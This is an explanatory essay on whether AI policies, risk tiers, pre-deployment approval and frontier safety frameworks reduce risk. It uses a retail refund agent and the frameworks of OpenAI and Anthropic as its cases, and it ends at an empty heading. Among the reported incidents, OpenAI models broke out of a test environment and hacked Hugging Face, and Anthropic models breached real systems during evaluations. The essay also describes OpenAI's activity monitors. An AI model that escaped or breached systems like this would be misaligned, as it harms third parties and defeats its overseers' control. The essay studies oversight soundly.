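# Do Written Policies, Pre-Deployment Approval and Risk Tiers Control AI Risk?

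## The three instruments and how to judge whether they work

AI governance is the rules, offices and procedures that companies and governments use to try to keep AI systems from doing harm. Much of it relies on three instruments. A written policy states what people must and must not do with AI. A risk tier is a category that determines which requirements apply to a system. Pre-deployment approval is permission that a company or government must give before anyone releases a system or puts it to use.

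In most organisations the three instruments work in sequence. The policy defines the tiers and sets requirements for each, someone assigns the system to a tier, and an approver checks before release that the team has met that tier's requirements. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) publish policies of this kind, called safety frameworks, for severe risks. Laws that define risk classes, such as the European Union's AI Act, work in a similar way. A small firm that buys a chatbot may have only a short policy and a form.

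Canada's federal government has published an unusually complete set of linked instruments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support official decisions about people. A department that wants such a system first fills in the Secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

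Suppose a project scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. Strong mitigation answers reduce the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II. Before the directive's latest amendment, which the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates to June 2025, that reduction could remove the need for a senior official's approval. A Level II system needed no approval to operate, a Level III system needed approval from the deputy head (the department's most senior official), and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board. At Levels III and IV, a human also had to make the final decision in each case.

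Companies can also use tiers to decide who must approve a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA scores its models from 1 to 5. At the two lowest scores, engineers only have to document their test results. A score of 4 requires approval from a business unit leader, and a score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee.

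### A refund agent passes through the chain

In an invented example, an online retailer wants an AI agent to handle customer refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. This one would read customers' messages, look up their orders and refund their money.

The retailer's head of compliance wrote the rule a year before the project, as part of a three-tier AI policy that the executives adopted. The division of labour is similar to the one in guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in which leaders define permitted uses and escalation routes while product teams design, test and monitor the agent. The head of compliance knew the law and the business, but she did not know that anyone would propose a refund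 agent or what the next year's models would be able to do. When she put "systems that affect customers financially" in the middle tier, she was thinking of a pricing tool.

The retailer also has a written returns policy, which is easy to confuse with its AI policy. It allows returns within thirty days in the original packaging, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to turn existing operating procedures and policy documents into the agent's instructions, so a text that clerks used to apply with some common sense now directs the agent. The AI policy binds the employees who build and run the agent, while the returns policy is supposed to bind the agent itself. Employees can therefore follow the AI policy fully and still launch an agent that ignores the returns policy.

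The product manager assigns a tier to each kind of action by asking how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, asked the same questions about every type of internal IT request. Its agent now resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The retailer's product manager sets similar tiers. Looking up an order is low risk. Refunds of up to $200 are medium risk, and the agent may pay them on its own. Larger refunds go to an employee. OpenAI also lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until confidence in the agent grows.

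She knows the design better than anyone else in the chain, but she also has a launch date. She cannot know how customers will write once they realise that software is reading their complaints, so some of her answers on the form are guesses. Under the Canadian questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it means that unknown risks are scored as low.

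The director of customer operations signs because the policy has him approve systems in the middle tier. He has the form and a test report. The engineers ran the agent on 2,000 old refund requests and compared its decisions with the clerks'. As IMDA recommends, they also checked whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. The director did not see the tests and would not know which ones were missing. He must decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards, is tolerable. IMDA leaves that judgement to each organisation. Bengio and colleagues report that developers of general-purpose models have no established way to validate such decisions before release. The signature shows that a person with authority accepted the risk on the information he had, but it doesn't show how good that information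 was.

### Four levels of evidence

The question of whether the three instruments worked covers four different claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the rule exists, which anyone can confirm by finding the document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes stopping there as a "measurement trap", in which an organisation counts the policies it has written and the training it has delivered instead of outcomes.

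Next, the rule may be specific enough to be broken. A single log entry would prove a breach of "No refund above $200 without a named employee's approval", but no event would clearly violate "We will use AI responsibly in customer service". Specificity matters because, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one function of a safety framework is to set practices before risks materialise so that internal teams, regulators and the public can scrutinise them. The study scores frameworks on each criterion, from 0% if the company does not mention it to 75% or more if it gives substantial detail, so a high score is mostly evidence about the text.

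The third claim is that people, or the agent, follow the rule. The document can't show this, so checking it requires logs, audits or witnesses, and even these can mislead. If the employee who reviews large refunds approves each one within four seconds, the log will still show perfect compliance. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the documents and procedures a rule calls for without changing the practice it was meant to change. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, because a very low override rate may point to rubber-stamping.

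Finally, harm may fall compared with what would have happened without the rule. Compliance does not guarantee this. A fraudster who learns of the $200 limit can claim $190 five times, and every payment will be within the limit. Losses can also fall for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a better model or a quieter season. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) draws a related distinction between a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it, and the assurance that third parties can provide. It warns that commitments based on weak evidence may be misdirected or even counterproductive.

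A company can test the fourth claim directly for common harms. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 refund requests a week, the agent gets 2% of them wrong, and the retailer applies a new checking rule to a random half. If the rule halves the error rate, there will be about 100 errors that week in the half without the rule and 50 in the half with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

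This does not work for rare harms. An excellent rule might reduce one type of AI disaster from an average of once in 50 years to once in 100. If disasters arrive independently at a constant rate *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Over three years, that is 97% with the rule and 94% without it. Three years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.03 times as likely if the rule works as if it does nothing, which is very weak evidence. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 years without a disaster. Pooling ten companies would cut this to 30 years, but only if their rules were alike and their risks independent, and the risks are probably not independent when companies copy each other's methods.

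The rules are new, which makes their effects even harder to judge. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too soon to assess in detail how new legal requirements would affect risk. Their examples included SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. They also found little incident reporting, so some harms never reach a public record, and no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Because the models change, comparing the year before a policy with the year after it means comparing two generations of AI. Approval adds another difficulty, because nobody can observe what a rejected system would have done or find out whether rejecting it prevented any harm.

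Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. So missing evidence at the fourth level should count only a little against a young rule aimed at a rare disaster, and not at all in its favour. One has to look at earlier signs, such as whether the rule changes the conduct it targets, and at older industries with longer records.

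### What changes when the system is an agent

Two terms from IMDA help to show how the refund agent differs from conventional software. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it decides for itself how to pursue a goal. A program that applies a fixed refund formula may have a wide action-space, but it has almost no autonomy, and a tester can work through its branches. When the director signed for the agent, he approved an action-space, from which the agent later chooses actions for each customer.

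Steps that are harmless one by one can be harmful in sequence. Suppose an agent looks up an order, changes the email address on the account at the customer's request, and then pays a refund to a new card. The permissions allow each step, but together the steps look like theft by someone who has taken over the account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines a policy as a fixed function of the whole sequence of steps, which software can evaluate while the agent runs. Instructions in the agent's prompt do not qualify, because they influence only what the model is likely to do, whereas a block on the payment tool holds whatever the model outputs. IMDA's practical advice also favours access controls over written instructions, especially for higher-risk actions.

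The approved system may also change. In June the retailer's supplier updates the underlying model, and in July an engineer gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit, but the form in the compliance folder still describes the agent as it was in March. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that existing governance frameworks assume the configuration at deployment fixes the constraints under which an agent operates. One remedy is to reopen the review after certain changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. IMDA would allow a light check for small prompt edits but suggests that a new model or greater autonomy may need a full governance review. Either approach works only if the engineer who adds the store-credit tool recognises that the change triggers a review.

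Speed is another problem. At three minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 weekly requests would take 500 hours, which is the work of a dozen full-time employees and would wipe out most of the savings. So people check the large refunds in advance and a sample of the others afterwards. If an update late on a Friday evening leads the agent to read the thirty-day limit as ninety, it will have handled some 3,500 requests under the wrong rule by Monday morning. Adding more approvals is not a simple fix. IMDA warns that people who must continuously approve an agent's actions tire of the alerts and come to trust the machine too much.

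Agents also interact with other agents. In an IMDA example that fits the retailer well, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. One agent might promise a customer a refund that the other refuses, even though both had passed their own tests and had valid signatures on file.

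## What frontier companies' safety policies commit them to

The retailer's refund agent runs on a model built by another company. If that supplier is a frontier company, it probably has its own written policy, which concerns harms far larger than a wrong refund. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, including existential threats.

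Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. These frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold, the company will have stated, stronger safeguards in place before it continues work or release. The value of such a commitment depends on what counts as a safeguard, whether work stops without it, who decides, and how easily the company can rewrite the text.

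### The parts of a framework

A company first chooses which risks to cover. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new, that tests can anticipate, and that would be instant or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI lists a model's ability to replicate itself and its tendency to undermine safeguards as "research categories", which it mainly promises to study further. So a danger that nobody can yet measure gets weaker treatment, even if it could be very large.

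The thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic overlap only in part.

| Area | OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Anthropic (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone | Significant help for people with basic technical training, or a substitute for the few experts who could design a new weapon |
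| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | No threshold |
| AI research | High: worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Replaces the entire research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |
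| Sabotage by the AI itself | No threshold of its own | Wide access, heavy reliance and enough autonomy to make catastrophic sabotage plausible |

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would otherwise have brought. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at the doubled pace multiplies it by 81. A company whose automated research had tripled its pace of progress would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but that speed alone would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

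The safeguards are concrete for today's models and much less so for later ones. For models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current set. These include classifiers (AI filters that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the model. For more advanced capabilities, Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and calls its list of possible measures illustrative. Neither company's phrase sets a numerical limit, so how strict the requirement is depends on who judges whether a developer has met it.

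OpenAI's policy is firmer than Anthropic's on stopping work. OpenAI may not release a model at the High threshold without sufficient safeguards. At the Critical threshold, it must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Development may then resume, but the safeguards must be good enough during development as well as at release. This clause has already mattered in practice, because OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. Anthropic no longer has such a general clause. It promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, and would "strongly consider" a pause in all others.

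Executives make the final decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

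No outsider can veto a release under either policy. Anthropic must commission an external review if the trustees request one, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public risk report omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but the company may proceed anyway. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the results were safe.

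Both companies can change their rules. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the trustees, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra might have reached that threshold. People who revise a rule with a real case in front of them know more than its first drafters did, but they also know what they would have to give up to keep it.

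Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do.

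### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason and a supporting quotation for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

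The gap between 18% and 54% helps distinguish what nobody yet knows how to write from what most companies have left out. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39%, so low scores there partly reflect an immature science. In governance, the combined best practices would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or give their internal auditors a role without a scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having such an officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit.

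SaferAI's researchers also found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most significant actions, including pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause could release a dangerous model without considering one and still comply with its policy. Outsiders therefore cannot predict the company's decision from such wording or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Companies also often promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting others hold them to account.

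Some flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows which tests will suit next year's models. But most frameworks are also unclear about matters such as who can stop a release, and uncertainty about future tests does much less to justify that.

The scores measure what the frameworks say and don't show how companies behave. The criteria also give more credit for having a commitment than for how wise it is, and a different team might have scored some of them differently. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers many practices outside the frameworks. It had 33 indicators in six domains when SaferAI's researchers wrote. Frameworks also change quickly. Within about three months, Anthropic replaced the text that had earned it first place.

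### Anthropic's retreat from the pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. In the second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

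Anthropic loosened several details of its policy before it loosened its commitment to pause. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a prompt for further tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month in which it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic said that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but the company made it just as the stricter wording would have begun to apply.

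Version 3, of 24 February 2026, went much further. It removed the pledge to pause and split the policy into plans that Anthropic intends to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry. Many earlier promises became recommendations, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change by reviewing its own record. It credited the old policy with real results, because the need to meet ASL-3 pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But its tests could not settle whether models had crossed some thresholds, and governments had moved slowly. It also thought one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest security standard was "currently not possible" and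 would likely need help from national security agencies.

The central argument is that developers face a collective action problem. The world's risk depends on all of them, so if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also depends on the assumption that a race with Anthropic near the front is safer than one without it, which Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing.

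Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Roadmap sets goals, such as research projects on extreme security, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Each Risk Report estimates the overall risk from the company's models, including some that only its own staff use, and gives its reasons for going ahead. The company's duty is now to explain the level of risk rather than to keep it below a set limit.

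Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they changed their minds about the revision while studying it. They were rather negative at first, mainly because without its public pledge to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks such a pledge faces scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas one that reports high risk and justifies the release anyway will draw less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

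A comparison with the alternatives persuaded them. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and proceeded under an exception, which would have rewarded the company for understating the risk it added. They preferred that it retreat from the pledge openly. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of the redactions.

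Critics of the revision see it as a breach of trust. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic did not correct them, although a footnote had always allowed exceptions. Some critics also argue that the original promise was stronger than the company now suggests. If Anthropic could withdraw its best-known commitment when it became hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on the new ones. Being honest about the retreat doesn't resolve this problem, because the pledge to pause was valuable only if it held when pausing was difficult.

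The timing gives the critics some support. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the model's potential for sabotage without waiting for it to reach the threshold.

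The four revisions since then point in different directions:

- In April, version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the trustees the power to demand external reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- In July, version 3.4 obliged Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions, but reduced the guaranteed readership of the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

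Version 3.4 also narrowed the AI research threshold, which can now be crossed only if the overall rate of progress rises. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but under the July text this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is not a sign of that.

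Anthropic's (2026) page for the policy still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December 2026, but more changes are likely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes plans for a policy covering how fast AI development should proceed as well as which models are safe to deploy.

### Clauses about competitors

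The footnote that softened Anthropic's old pledge became broader over time. Williams and Freund recount that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

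OpenAI has a similar clause. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a second company's filters prevent less harm. But the risks that several companies add can accumulate. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10% chance of some disaster, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. If five developers relax theirs because each adds so little, the risk rises to 15%. OpenAI's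 promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's limits how far it can relax them, but it still makes that developer the standard of comparison. SaferAI's researchers warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

The current version of Anthropic's policy reverses the default. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the company would then stay with the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

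Anthropic sets demanding conditions for delaying highly capable models, meaning those past the AI research threshold. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. It will also delay until it matches its competitors' protection if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. In a close race between secretive companies, neither condition is likely to hold, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It also promises to try to match any single competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it need not delay a release to do so. The board and the trustees must approve the Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

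### When the law enforces a company's own rules

Only concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary framework. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to give these frameworks legal force while letting the companies write much of the content.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it). A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SaferAI's researchers note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish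 frameworks. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union gives companies less freedom over what their safety policies contain. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's risk management criteria.

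A company that writes its own binding commitments has a reason to make them vague, so a small penalty for breaking them can weaken the wording more than it improves the company's conduct. Suppose a framework requires a full round of safety tests every three months, the tests are running three days late, and each day's delay to a launch costs the company $5 million. Waiting would cost $15 million, while launching on time would bring a fine of at most $1 million and some bad publicity. The fine is too small to make the company wait, but its lawyers can avoid both the delay and the penalty by writing "regularly" instead of "every three months" in the framework.

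Anthropic's early experience shows how exact figures in a policy can create breaches, even though no such law applied at the time. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that one set of evaluations had been three days late. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. The revised policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It explained that testing every three months had favoured frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet calculate such a buffer reliably. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that only wanted to report fewer breaches would have made the same changes.

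Some pressures favor firmer commitments. A regulator can ask what a vague clause means, customers and employees may prefer a company with firm promises, and SaferAI's ranking makes soft wording visible. California's requirement to publish a justification also makes it harder for companies to weaken their policies unnoticed, though it does not prevent them from doing so.

Companies can also keep their legal duties and their more ambitious promises in separate documents. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its statutory obligations in a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, which relates its practices to California's law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This lets a company promise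 more than the law requires without being fined for falling short. The promises people quote most often, such as OpenAI's halt at the Critical threshold, may therefore not be enforceable in court.

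## Whether those policies changed what companies did

A promise to add safeguards or stop work at a threshold requires no action until one of the company's models reaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as having reached such thresholds since May 2025, so outsiders can now compare some of the promises with what the companies did. It is harder to tell why the companies did it. A company that does what its framework requires may be acting because of the framework, a frightening incident or commercial interest, and its behaviour looks the same from outside in each case.

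### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. It used classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons questions and tightened security to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

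In February 2026, Anthropic credited its policy with driving this work. That is believable, because once a company has said publicly that it won't release a certain kind of model without filters, the launch date depends on the filters, and managers will find people to build them. But this is the company's own account of why it behaved well, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given a different one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted a reply to critics in which Amodei attributed the strength of the biological safeguards to worrying results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and to potential attempts at bioweapons misuse that the company had seen and blocked.

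Both accounts can be true. The policy required Anthropic to test for this danger, and the results may have persuaded its leaders more than the policy's wording did. If so, a rule that required only the testing might have had much of the same effect.

In a smaller case, Anthropic staff recorded their motive at the time. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and said they were practising for obligations that the policy might impose in future. So the policy changed how Anthropic examined a risk before requiring it to, although the result was an assessment and two reviews of it rather than a new safeguard.

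### OpenAI's handling of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

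OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitored all the model's work as an agent, and planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

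Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also built a new monitoring system. Small detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which is more than a company would need to spend just to look careful.

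OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests. It refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It has since released Astra to the public.

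### What the framework added to the Hugging Face response

In July, before any of these announcements, two other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcements connect different steps to different events. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause alongside OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, so readers could easily assume that the promise caused the pause.

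| What OpenAI did | Reason in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August | Higher safety standards after both events |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | Possible Critical capability |
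| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools | Possible Critical capability |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions | Critical designation |

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework works.

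The monitoring is better evidence, because OpenAI described two stages of it. Its general rule was to monitor reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. This addition is the part of the monitoring most plausibly due to the threshold.

OpenAI never had to halt development completely in public view. Its framework required it to stop development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, before it had designated the model Critical, it stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest. The largest run resumed four days before OpenAI announced the designation. OpenAI may well have complied with the text, since it had defined stricter requirements by then, and acting on a suspicion was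 more cautious than waiting for proof. But outsiders cannot tell whether it would have kept its promise if adequate safeguards had taken a year to build.

Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had already dropped its own pledge to pause. Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both companies then reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. So a company with a halt clause and a company without one reacted similarly to similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents caused much of the slowdown, although two companies are far too few to settle it. A source also told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model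 delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

### The 2023 White House commitments

The ASL-3 and Astra cases concern two companies that mostly described their own conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments under a White House initiative that began in 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The paper uses a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

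The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The companies had made essentially the same promises, so differences in wording cannot explain much of the gap between OpenAI and the rest.

A company may score zero on this rubric because it did nothing, or because it did something and didn't disclose it. Silence is easiest to excuse in security, where a detailed description could help a thief, though a company can still disclose that it has a programme against insider theft without explaining how it works. A high score doesn't prove that a promise changed anything, since a company that already tested its models before 2023 would earn credit for continuing to do so. The study is good evidence that many companies did not show they had kept their promises,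 but much weaker evidence about what they did in private or what they would have done if the White House had never asked.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's rules

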